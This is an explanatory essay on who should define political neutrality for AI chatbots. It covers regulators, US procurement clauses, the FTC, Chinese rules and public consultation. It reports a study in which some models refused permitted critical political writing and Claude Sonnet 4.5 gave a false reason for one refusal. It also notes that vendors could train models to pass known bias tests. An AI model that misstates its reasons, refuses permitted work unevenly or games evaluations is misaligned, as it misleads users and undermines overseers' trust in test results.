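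The bank's assistant might tell the saver what usually suits people in their late fifties with small mortgages. The bank must also follow the Consumer Duty, an FCA rule that requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers. But if the bank issued the mortgage, it loses £1,000 of interest when the saver pays off the loan. An auditor could check whether the assistant recommends repayment less often when the bank issued the mortgage.

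The adviser remains responsible for the recommendation, whatever software produced it. Under the new rules the adviser could limit the advice to this decision, although the mortgage rate and the pension guarantee would still be relevant. Even an independent adviser may have a conflict of interest, because the rules on independence forbid commissions from product providers but not fees from the client. An adviser who charges 0.75% of the pension each year loses £150 a year if the client takes £20,000 out of it.

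Some financial firms have put their apps inside ChatGPT, and the review warns that customers may not know whether the firm, the model's vendor or someone else is responsible when something goes wrong. It also notes that a commercial AI product could "appear to provide neutral assistance" while its owner has optimised it for revenue.

### Who enforces the duties?

In Britain, the Treasury decides which financial activities need a licence. The FCA writes the detailed rules and can punish firms that break them, and the Financial Ombudsman rules on customers' complaints. General chatbots are outside this system because the FCA's published position is that their users do not receive regulated advice. Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this position deserves serious scrutiny.

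The challenge has some force, because the licensing rules depend on what a firm does, not on the technology it uses. A chatbot that reads someone's pension statement and tells them which fund to buy is doing a job very like an adviser's. General remarks, such as that young people can usually take the risk of holding more shares, are much less like advice. Sheldon Mills, who wrote the July review, accepted that personal recommendations could blur the boundary, and recommended that the FCA consider within three to six months whether to adapt it (Insurance Journal (2026)).

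So far the FCA has preferred milder measures. In October 2026 Jessica Rusu, a senior FCA official, asked AI companies to provide clear disclaimers. Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, reports that 40% of young investors wrongly believe that the FCA regulates chatbots. The FCA also said that month that it would not push for new legislation (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, Professional Adviser, 2026).

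Disclaimers don't make advice more suitable, though savers can learn from them that they have no right to compensation. Forcing chatbots to refuse would take away general advice that, in GPT-5.2's case, was mostly sound, and most people have no adviser to turn to instead. Having chatbots ask about a user's circumstances before recommending anything would help more than either measure, and a vendor could build that in without a licence.

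The General Medical Council sets standards for British doctors, and a tribunal can strike them off the register. A doctor who relies on a chatbot is still answerable for the treatment. Britain and the EU regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical use such as diagnosis. A vendor can therefore usually keep a general chatbot outside those rules by not presenting it as a medical product, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

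Legal advice is even less restricted. English law reserves a few activities for licensed people, such as conducting litigation and speaking for someone in most courts, but almost anyone may give general legal advice. Solicitors and barristers have regulators who can stop them practising, and their clients can complain to the Legal Ombudsman. A tenant who misses a deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date can't complain to the Ombudsman, and would probably have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

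## Can a buyer write neutrality into a contract?

No authority licenses general chatbots, so an organisation that wants a neutral one has to put the requirement in its contract. The US federal government has been trying to do this since July 2025. Officials have reworded the requirement several times, partly because companies objected that they could not promise to meet it.

### The executive order and the memo

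President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It says agencies may buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

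Under the second principle, ideological neutrality, models must not favour a political party or slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must also not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user prompted those judgements or they are "readily accessible" to the user.

The word "intentionally" makes the second part a rule about intentions, which Patten considers too permissive. A developer whose model leans left only because of its training text has not broken it. The exception loosens the rule further, because a user can get a speech against tariffs by asking for one, and a vendor can comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. Read literally, the second part would allow a vendor to favour one party as long as it published the instruction to do so,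 although an official could still reject the model under the first part.

The order also names only one side's dogma. It describes DEI as including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, but gives no example from the right. Two of its complaints concern an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers and a model that refused to celebrate white people's achievements but celebrated those of other races. A rule requiring accuracy and equal treatment would cover both failures without naming an ideology.

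The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending, told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles and the exception for users, but leaves out "such as DEI". It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memo lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems and does not require agencies to apply the principles to models they get under free open-source licences.

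Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides, and a contact point for complaints about biased outputs. If an agency thinks its planned use calls for more, it can also ask for system prompts, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and details of content filters and any changes made to satisfy foreign governments. Vought suggests that models serving the public may need this extra scrutiny. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, he expects truth-seeking to matter more than ideological neutrality.

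The memo sets no pass mark. It bans no particular model and only requires vendors to supply information, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Vendors also choose which bias tests to run. Grok was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test, but American readers judged it among the most slanted. Its vendor could truthfully submit whichever result looked better.

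### Three versions of one clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, so its standard terms reach much of the government. In March 2026 it published a first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed both principles. The draft named DEI again and dropped the exception for users, so a contractor that trained its model to write partisan speeches on request might have broken the clause.

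The March draft also let the government test a system at any time with its own benchmarks, keep those benchmarks secret, and suspend the system until the contractor fixed any problems. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, objects that the draft gave no standard for telling "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. State laws increasingly require companies to test for demographic bias, and a federal official might have treated that testing as ideological.

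A second draft followed on 17 June. It removed the reference to DEI but was stricter in other ways, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, and could no longer excuse a failure by pointing to a model provider's commercial practices. The draft listed ways ideology might enter a model, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. The government would have to reveal its tests only if it took action against a contractor over biased AI.

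GSA received more than 75 comments on this draft. Many companies that sell AI to the government build products on someone else's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, argues in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that these companies cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. They often learn of a change to the model only if its developer publishes release notes. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of how another company's model behaves.

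Small software companies objected to the secret tests and to the rule on training data. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) points out that every developer chooses its training data intentionally, because nobody can train a model on everything. An official who disliked the result could therefore say that almost any model broke the rule. The draft also set no minimum time for fixing a problem before the government could end the contract.

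Civil liberties groups wanted the principles removed altogether. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, called them "ill-defined" in comments it submitted with three other groups.

GSA issued the current version of the clause at the end of September 2026, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Formal rulemaking will follow. The clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and other products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It overrides a company's own terms of service where the two conflict.

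Under the new wording quoted by Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to answer factual questions, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The new wording drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements and most references to the Unbiased AI Principles.

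The government kept its right to run automated tests on a model. It can check whether the model is biased, truthful and safe, whether it produces "unsolicited ideological content", and anything else that officials choose to add. The June draft allowed it to suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, but the October version allows suspension "at any time". Contractors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the Unbiased AI Principles, although the clause no longer lists those principles.

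| Text | What the contractor must do | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Supply a model developed in line with both principles | The agency ends the contract after a period to fix the problem, and charges the vendor for removing the system |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | Meet both principles and supply documents | The agency ends the contract if the vendor refuses to correct the problem |
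| GSA draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure both principles | Suspension until fixed, and reasonable removal costs |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | "Ensure" both principles | Suspension until fixed, and removal costs up to a limit set in each contract |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Use "reasonable efforts" to make factual answers accurate and objective | Suspension at any time, and removal costs up to 25% of the affected order |

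If an agency ends a $2 million order because of the contractor's failure and spends $700,000 removing the system, the contractor now owes at most $500,000. This cap makes the financial risk easier to estimate. But a contractor could meet every written duty and still lose business because an official disliked some answers. Federal agencies can usually end contracts for their own convenience, so the power to suspend changes less than it seems to. The undefined tests matter more, because they influence what a cautious vendor trains its model to avoid.

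Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). She thought the removal reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the groups that had joined EPIC, also preferred the new version but warned that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "objectivity" broadly.

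### Different wording in different agencies

Under the executive order, agencies must still require compliance with both principles in every new LLM contract. An agency that used only GSA's October wording might therefore fall short. Some departments have written their own terms.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting staff, includes a complete contract clause. Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, the system's default answers may not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for bias, using pairs of opposing prompts where feasible, recheck compliance every year, and give advance notice of changes likely to affect neutrality. The department can withhold payment if a contractor does not fix a failure within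 a set period.

This is much more specific than GSA's clause, but "any viewpoint" goes too far. Suppose a user asks whether burning coal warms the climate. A truthful answer disadvantages the view that it doesn't, so the contractor would break the neutrality rule by following the truth-seeking rule. The department does not specify which rule takes priority. For now, it excludes the contracts for running its national laboratories from the letter because it has not worked out how to apply the policy to research.

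The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October, the day after GSA's clause became mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates: one helps staff choose what information to request, one sets out what bidders should submit, and one supplies contract language. The White House's principles are mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the wording to the context and risk of a purchase. A vendor could therefore sell the same model to three agencies that each define neutrality differently.

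None of the October reports on GSA's clause and the Pentagon's templates describes an agency punishing a vendor for a biased model, which is unsurprising because GSA's clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks by early December. The best-known clash between the government and an AI vendor was with Anthropic, before the March draft. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls it a "very public breakup", reportedly over whether the government could use the company's models for all lawful purposes rather than over bias. ACT nevertheless cites the dispute as a reason to fear that officials will enforce vague terms arbitrarily.

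### Why vague terms fail

The words "neutral" and "objective" do not specify which of many possible standards a vendor must meet, so somebody has to choose one after both sides have signed. The vendor chooses if the agency relies on the vendor's documents, as OMB's memo allows, and an official chooses if the agency runs its own secret tests.

Suppose a homeowner asks a federal chatbot whether to buy flood insurance, and the answer mentions that rising seas are increasing the risk. One official might consider this a useful fact, and another might call it unsolicited ideological content. Under a later administration, an official might object to an answer that calls immigrants "illegal aliens". In either case, the vendor could not have learned from the contract what to avoid. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said of the October clause that "ideological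 content" could mean very different things to different people.

Some vagueness is sensible, however, because no vendor can control every sentence a model writes. A vendor whose model met the standard in 99.9% of its answers would still break an absolute promise 1,000 times in every million. A promise of "reasonable efforts" is therefore more honest than a promise to "ensure" neutrality, and a court can judge it by what the vendor did.

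GSA's rule on reporting bias shows how a vague duty can discourage testing. A contractor must tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially increases bias, so a contractor that never looks for bias will have nothing to report. The Energy Department's yearly tests partly fix this.

### Why precise terms fail too

The contractors' coalition asked GSA to replace "neutral, nonpartisan" with "objective, testable criteria". If a contract listed 200 political questions and required balanced answers to 95% of them, the vendor could train its model on those questions and leave every other answer as it was. ACT accepts that disclosing specific tests carries this risk. As a compromise, it asks that the government describe its benchmarks in general terms when the parties sign and be barred from changing that description later.

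A model can also fail a strict pass mark through bad luck. If it gives balanced answers 95% of the time, it will fail a random 200-question test with a 95% pass mark about four times in ten. A buyer that ended the contract after one narrow failure would often be reacting to chance.

Test results also go out of date, because a vendor may replace the model a few months after it passes or change the system prompt overnight. GSA's March draft asked contractors to use reasonable effort to give the government access to a successor model for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the technology blogger Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers copy this part of GSA's approach, combining notice of a change with access to the new model and their own tests.

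A precise contract can also turn one side's opinion into a rule. A list of approved words has to include "undocumented immigrants", "illegal aliens" or both. If officials list systemic racism as an ideological dogma, they have taken a position on whether it exists, and their successors could reverse that position by editing the list. A buyer can avoid much of this by specifying precisely who judges the answers, how they judge them and what happens afterwards, without dictating the answers.

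### A specification for a housing assistant

Suppose a US state's housing department wants an AI assistant for its website. Tenants and landlords will ask it about repairs, deposits, rent aid and evictions, and some will ask whether the state's housing policy is good. The contract could include these terms.

| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Scope | The standard covers default answers from the assistant as the public uses it, including its system prompt and sources, in English and Spanish. If a user asks for one side's case, the assistant must help either side equally well. |
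| Plain answers | The assistant states plainly what the law requires, who qualifies for help and what the evidence has settled. This term overrides the next one. |
| Contested topics | On the 20 topics in the annex, the assistant describes each main position in terms its supporters accept, and does not choose between them. |
| Raters | An independent research group, which the department pays and the vendor does not choose, recruits 500 residents from both sides of the listed topics. Housing lawyers check facts separately. |
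| Pass mark | On a scale from 0 to 1, each side's average approval is at least 0.60, the two averages differ by at most 0.05, and the gap on any one topic is at most 0.15. The lawyers find at least 97% of 500 answers about services correct and complete in each language. |
| Updates | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, system prompt or filters, with access to the new version. The old version stays in use until the new one passes. Urgent security fixes may go first and face the test afterwards. |
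| Complaints | The department replies within ten working days. A reviewer independent of both the department and the vendor hears appeals. |
| Failure | The vendor has 30 days to fix a failed test. After that the department may withhold a fifth of the monthly fee, and after 90 days it may end the contract. It may suspend the assistant immediately only for errors that could cost someone a home or a benefit. |
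| Publication | The department publishes the topics, method, scores, complaints and system prompt, except for security instructions. It releases the test questions after each test. |

The scope has to cover the whole product because the department's own system prompt and web pages can slant an answer even if the model is balanced. The scope excludes tools that staff use to draft advice for ministers or legislators, which would need different terms.

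Whoever writes the list of contested topics has the most power. The department could include a topic only if at least 20% of residents hold each of two opposing positions and outside experts agree that the evidence does not settle the matter. Rent control would probably qualify, but whether a landlord may evict someone without going to court would not, because that is settled law. To stop the governor's party from controlling the list, the contract could require members of both parties on the legislature's housing committee to approve it, and allow changes only once a year. This would protect the two main parties better than it would protect people outside them.

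The raters would judge answers to five new questions on each topic, or 100 answers in all. If 20 people from each side rated every answer, the research group would need 4,000 ratings, or eight from each of 500 residents. Paying each resident $10 would cost $5,000, plus the research group's fee. A topic with three main positions would need three groups of raters and 50% more ratings.

Chance differences between raters limit how strict the pass mark can be. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each side gives 100 ratings per topic, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.08 on one topic. Averaging over 20 topics shrinks this to about 0.02. The contract can therefore limit the overall gap to 0.05, but has to allow 0.15 on a single topic.

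The PARETO study suggests that a vendor could meet this standard. When GPT was instructed to give balanced answers, its answers would pass on both averages. Its default answers would fail because the gap between the two sides was too wide, and Claude's would narrowly fail. Grok's would probably break the limit for single topics. Those ratings were for national issues, so housing questions might produce different scores. Since only the instructions differed between GPT's passing and failing answers, a vendor might be able to pass just by rewriting the system prompt.

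Both sides might approve of a false answer, so the lawyers check facts separately and the rule on plain answers takes priority over approval. The assistant should give an accurate answer about how quickly landlords must return a deposit, even if landlords dislike it.

The vendor would know the topics and the method in advance, but not the questions. If it responded by training the model to treat rent control fairly in general, the department would get what it wanted. The research group could also test a few unlisted topics and publish those scores without counting them, to show whether the vendor had improved the model only on the listed topics.

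A full test after every small update would be slow. For minor changes, the research group could put the same 100 questions to the old and new versions and send raters only the answers that had changed in substance. If 15 had changed, the group would need 600 ratings from 75 people, which would cost $750.

Complaints would reveal problems that the test missed. If a landlord complained that the assistant had called all evictions cruel, and the reviewer agreed, the research group would add similar questions to the next test. The department should publish rejected complaints too, so that people can see whether the reviewer treats tenants and landlords alike.

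### What the vendor would still decide

Even this contract would leave the vendor with most of the choices that shape an answer. The vendor would still choose the training text, write the guidelines for the people who rate replies during training, and decide how the model handles anything the contract does not mention. If the assistant gave 500,000 answers a year, a test of 100 answers would cover 0.02% of them. The vendor would also largely determine how the assistant behaved in long conversations, since the test's raters would see only single replies.

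On the contested topics, the vendor would decide which position came first and which argument got the most vivid example. The department could require a random order, but it could not write a rule for every sentence. It would also depend on the vendor to report changes. If the vendor adjusted a filter without telling anyone, the department would find out only by regularly repeating old questions and noticing different answers.

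Finally, the vendor could refuse the terms. The contractors' coalition told GSA that major model providers do not negotiate their standard terms, and a state housing department has much less bargaining power than the federal government. If no vendor would sign, the department could still run the same test on several assistants, buy the one that did best, and repeat the test before each renewal.

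## Who should decide what neutrality means?

A contract covers only the buyer's service, and most people use chatbots that no public body has bought. For those products, somebody else has to decide which questions are contested, what counts as slant, and how far a user may change the default answer. Vendors, governments, regulators, professions, independent assessors, the public and users all have some claim to decide.

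A good decision-maker would know the context of people's questions and gain nothing from a particular answer. It would be accountable to the people it affects, and its mistakes would be quick to correct.

### Vendors that compete openly

Each vendor could publish its own definition of neutrality and let customers choose. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt favour such a market because no single authority or company would control what people hear.

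American newspapers developed roughly this way. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* cites research that found almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics in 1870 openly advertised their tie to a party. As printing became cheaper and journalism more professional in the twentieth century, papers also began to compete on neutral reporting. Chatbots might follow the same path, since participants from every party in Hall's study rated unslanted answers higher in quality.

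Vendors know their products best and can correct them within hours. But they want sales and political favour, and an owner can change a model's answer overnight because he dislikes it, as Musk did with Grok. The market also offers less choice than the number of brands suggests. Truth Search runs on another company's engine and still scored left of centre. Gab's Arya is more distinctive, rating Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70, but it was not a dependable source of conservative views. When Brookings asked it 80 questions three times each, it changed its answer on 42.5% of them.

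Brookings also worries that rival political chatbots would further divide an already divided public. Defenders of competition can reply that an openly partisan product misleads fewer people than one that hides its slant. That is true for people who pick a chatbot, but many others read only the summary at the top of a search page. Competition also corrects only the faults that customers can see, and a reader can't easily notice an argument the system left out.

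### What the Fairness Doctrine did

One argument for letting governments decide is that voters can remove a government but not a vendor, and a legislature can bind every vendor at once. One objection is that a ruling party gains when chatbots speak well of it.

The United States tried to enforce balance in broadcasting from 1949 to 1987. Under the Fairness Doctrine, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to air contrasting views on them. Stations did not have to give each side equal time. In 1969 the Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* because broadcast frequencies were too scarce for most people to have one.

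By 1985 the FCC was asking whether its rule was still constitutional and whether it had a "chilling" effect, with stations avoiding controversy so they would not have to air replies. It repealed the doctrine in August 1987. According to Pew Research Center, it did so because the growth of cable television had eased the scarcity and because stations might be avoiding important issues. An appeal court upheld the repeal in 1989 without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional (Magarian (2012)).

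*Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1997) examines what radio stations broadcast after the doctrine ended. Informational programming soon increased sharply, as would be expected if the doctrine had discouraged it. But music listeners were moving from AM to FM in the same years, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute. A working paper by Pienkny compares local markets and finds that new syndicated talk shows went mostly to places that had little talk radio in 1980. That fits the idea that the doctrine had held talk radio back, though cheap distribution could also explain why the shows went to those places.

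The doctrine probably made some stations avoid controversy, even though it required them to cover it. An AI vendor under a similar rule could comply most easily by refusing to discuss politics, as Google did with elections in 2024.

### Limits on compelled neutrality

An American government would struggle to impose such a rule on chatbots, because chatbots don't use scarce broadcast frequencies. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to attacks in newspapers. The law's defenders argued that a few owners controlled the press, much as people now argue about AI companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to display as protected expression. It added that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private speech.

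Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that training and instructing a model involve similar editorial judgements, and that users have their own right to receive the results. They accept that the government can usually choose what speech to adopt when it buys a model for itself. So the executive order on federal purchases may be lawful, but the same demand on every vendor would not be.

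The courts have not settled how far this protection extends. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case about a teenager's death, declined to hold at that early stage that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. *Moody* was about choosing among posts that people had written, whereas a chatbot generates its own sentences, most of which no employee reads before a user does. Still, a law that required vendors to include particular political views would closely resemble the one the Court struck down in *Tornillo*.

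### The FTC and the states

Consumer law offers a less direct route by punishing deception instead of slant. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices, proposed a policy arguing that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends (FTC (2026)). Intentional steering would count, but errors caused by the technology's limits generally would not, according to lawyers at Inside Privacy (2026). A vendor could protect itself by disclosing its aims, but the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect.

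Elliot (2026), in *AI has an opinion and it usually leans left*, defends the proposal by arguing that people have a right to know a chatbot's agenda. The proposal's most attractive feature is that it would allow a socialist or a conservative chatbot as long as the vendor was open about its agenda.

To find a distortion, however, the FTC needs to know what the undistorted answer would have been. Public Knowledge and its allies reply that no such baseline exists, because nobody can turn a raw model into a useful assistant without choosing which answers to prefer. The FTC's own examples are also one-sided, and include a developer who corrects supposed "historical injustices" and a company that pursues "so-called 'equity'".

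The proposal could also subject companies to conflicting state and federal requirements. Colorado's AI law exposes them to liability for discriminatory outcomes, but Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses might break federal law. The FTC says federal law overrides state law where they conflict.

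Critics doubt that the FTC has found a real problem. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the agency names no deceived consumer, and Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, quotes the observation that all but one of the agency's examples are hypothetical. Consumer Federation of America (2026) argues that the proposal ties an independent agency to a political agenda. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave that argument some support when he presented the policy as a way to advance President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. A later commission could use the same theory against what models write about vaccines or the climate.

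A narrower rule would be easier to defend if it barred vendors from advertising equal treatment while secretly instructing their models to favour one party. A vendor that does this has made a specific false claim about its product, and even the three groups accept that the FTC may police marketing claims.

States have tried consumer law too. In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the rankings might be deceptive, although Microsoft's chatbot had declined to give one. Ranking presidents is largely a matter of opinion, and an elected official has an interest in how his own party's president is ranked.

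### China's content rules

China's government decides much more directly. Its rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. To test for this, a 2024 technical standard requires each provider to keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In a sample of each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a provider can't comply by refusing everything.

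These tests are as precise as American contractors asked their government to make its terms, so a Chinese vendor can know in advance whether it will pass. But the vendor's users can't vote out the party that wrote the tests, and the rules limit what they may publish against it.

### Do restrictive governments influence answers elsewhere?

A government's rules may also affect people in other countries. The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested for this in March 2026. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), published in July, compared five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

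The researchers gave ten models seven requests about four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and repeated every request five times. Of the 14,000 attempts, 13,524 produced a response. Two of the requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), and others were for an opinion or for text about violence. The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address and used the models without a consumer app. An automated classifier labelled the refusals, and it agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time on a separate sample.

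On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, though individual models differed widely.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
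| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Some refusals came with false explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer about Turkey's president on the ground that it avoided political figures "regardless of country", but it wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles every time the researchers asked.

The researchers could not determine the cause. Caution about protesters' safety may explain part of the gap, since most models refused flyers more often than limericks, and someone could go to prison for a flyer against the Thai king. Local law can't explain the whole gap either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, where people are free to criticise the government, but 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to avoid subjects that seem sensitive, regardless of local law.

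The models refused 41% of requests for opinions about both restrictive and permissive governments. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but less likely to recommend protesting against the restrictive ones, often because of the danger.

The study used only two kinds of critical request, and vendors change their models often, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. Some vendors have evidently built models that are less willing to help criticise a king who jails his critics than a president who doesn't, so an Australian who wants to protest outside the Saudi embassy gets less help from those models. Other vendors have avoided this.

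State influence can also reach users through the language they use. A study by researchers at American universities, published in *Nature* in May 2026, examined models trained on text that governments had influenced. ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). If none had, a state that controls its press can influence foreign models without contacting a vendor. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) fear that this could make state control of the media more persuasive, because a model's answers obscure where the influence came from.

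A government has a good claim to decide how its own services answer questions, within its constitution and subject to scrutiny by an opposition, but a much weaker claim to decide what private chatbots may tell citizens about the government.

### Regulators and professional bodies

A financial or medical regulator has usually seen years of complaints, so it knows which omissions hurt people. Its task is also manageable, because it can say what a doctor must tell a patient before surgery without deciding what neutrality means for abortion or taxes.

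But professions have a commercial interest, because their members sell the advice that chatbots give away. A lawyers' association could set a standard for eviction advice so high that only a lawyer would meet it. Regulators are slow. Their new rules often take effect months after publication, and a vendor may replace its model more than once in that time.

Including lay members and applying the same test to people would reduce the conflict of interest. If a chatbot gave complete answers to 85% of eviction questions and solicitors managed 80%, the association would find it hard to justify banning the chatbot. The delay matters less if the regulator sets a lasting duty, such as warning tenants about deadlines, and leaves the technical method to vendors. This solution works only for some questions, because no profession covers ordinary political conversation.

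### Independent assessors

An outside assessor does not sell chatbots or run for office, and it can give every vendor the same test. Brookings wants a shared standard for such tests so that the public does not have to rely on each company's own evaluation.

Assessors still need money, and they choose what to measure. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* notes that Meta funds the Oversight Board. Meta's Llama was one of the models tested. The results were unfavourable to Llama, but readers should not have to rely on such a result to trust the assessor's independence. NewsGuard also has a financial interest, because it sells its own ratings. Users also cannot remove an assessor whose definition of neutrality they reject.

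Hall proposes that assessors certify test methods and check vendors' claims about their models, but not tell vendors how to resolve disputed questions. He fears an expert-driven "monoculture" in what counts as truth. A single shared test could produce a monoculture, since every vendor would train its model to pass it. Publishing results on several measures, such as balanced approval, coverage of views and refusals, would make that less likely.

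Assessors readily find faults in AI systems but can't correct them. The Oversight Board asked AI companies to publish government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a law or company policy is the reason for a refusal. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but other AI companies don't have to follow this advice.

### The public

Ordinary people can judge whether an answer seems fair to them, and a representative panel of the public has no commercial interest in the product. AI companies have tried several ways of consulting the public.

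In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI, which asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers kept statements that had support across the main opinion groups and turned them into a "constitution" for training. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and included a principle favouring balanced information that reflects all sides.

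The researchers then trained two small models, one on each constitution. The models did equally well on language and mathematics and had similar political leanings, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on tests of nine social categories, such as age and disability. Both were experimental. The clearest effect on a released model came in 2024, when Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to the training of Claude 3.

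In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible replies to value-laden prompts, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. The rankings mostly matched the Spec. Where they did not, OpenAI clarified some passages but turned down other changes. For example, participants were more willing than OpenAI to let a model write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI kept its restriction because of the risk of large-scale persuasion.

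Later exercises have placed no stronger obligations on companies. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum with Meta, Microsoft and other companies in late 2025, but it was about AI agents, not political answers. The raters in the PARETO study judged political answers directly, but no vendor had promised to act on their scores.

A panel also has trouble with the questions on which people most need a decision. Anthropic's method dropped statements that divided the participants, so it could find a shared wish for balance but not settle how to describe abortion. Panels also measure the views of small groups imprecisely. In a panel of 1,000, a religious minority that makes up 2% of the population has about 20 members, and a result for them has a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points. Panel members may also approve of a false claim that they can't check.

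Organisers can recruit extra people from small groups and leave facts to specialists. It is harder to stop a company from accepting the advice it likes and ignoring the rest. The company could promise in advance to adopt any change that, say, 60% of each side supports, or to publish its reasons for refusing. OpenAI explained some of its refusals, which is better than giving no reasons, but it still made the final decision.

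### Users

Users know why they are asking and can correct a bad setting in seconds. Someone preparing for a debate may want only one side's arguments, while someone deciding how to vote may want both. User control also avoids many of the free-speech problems, because each person chooses only for themselves.

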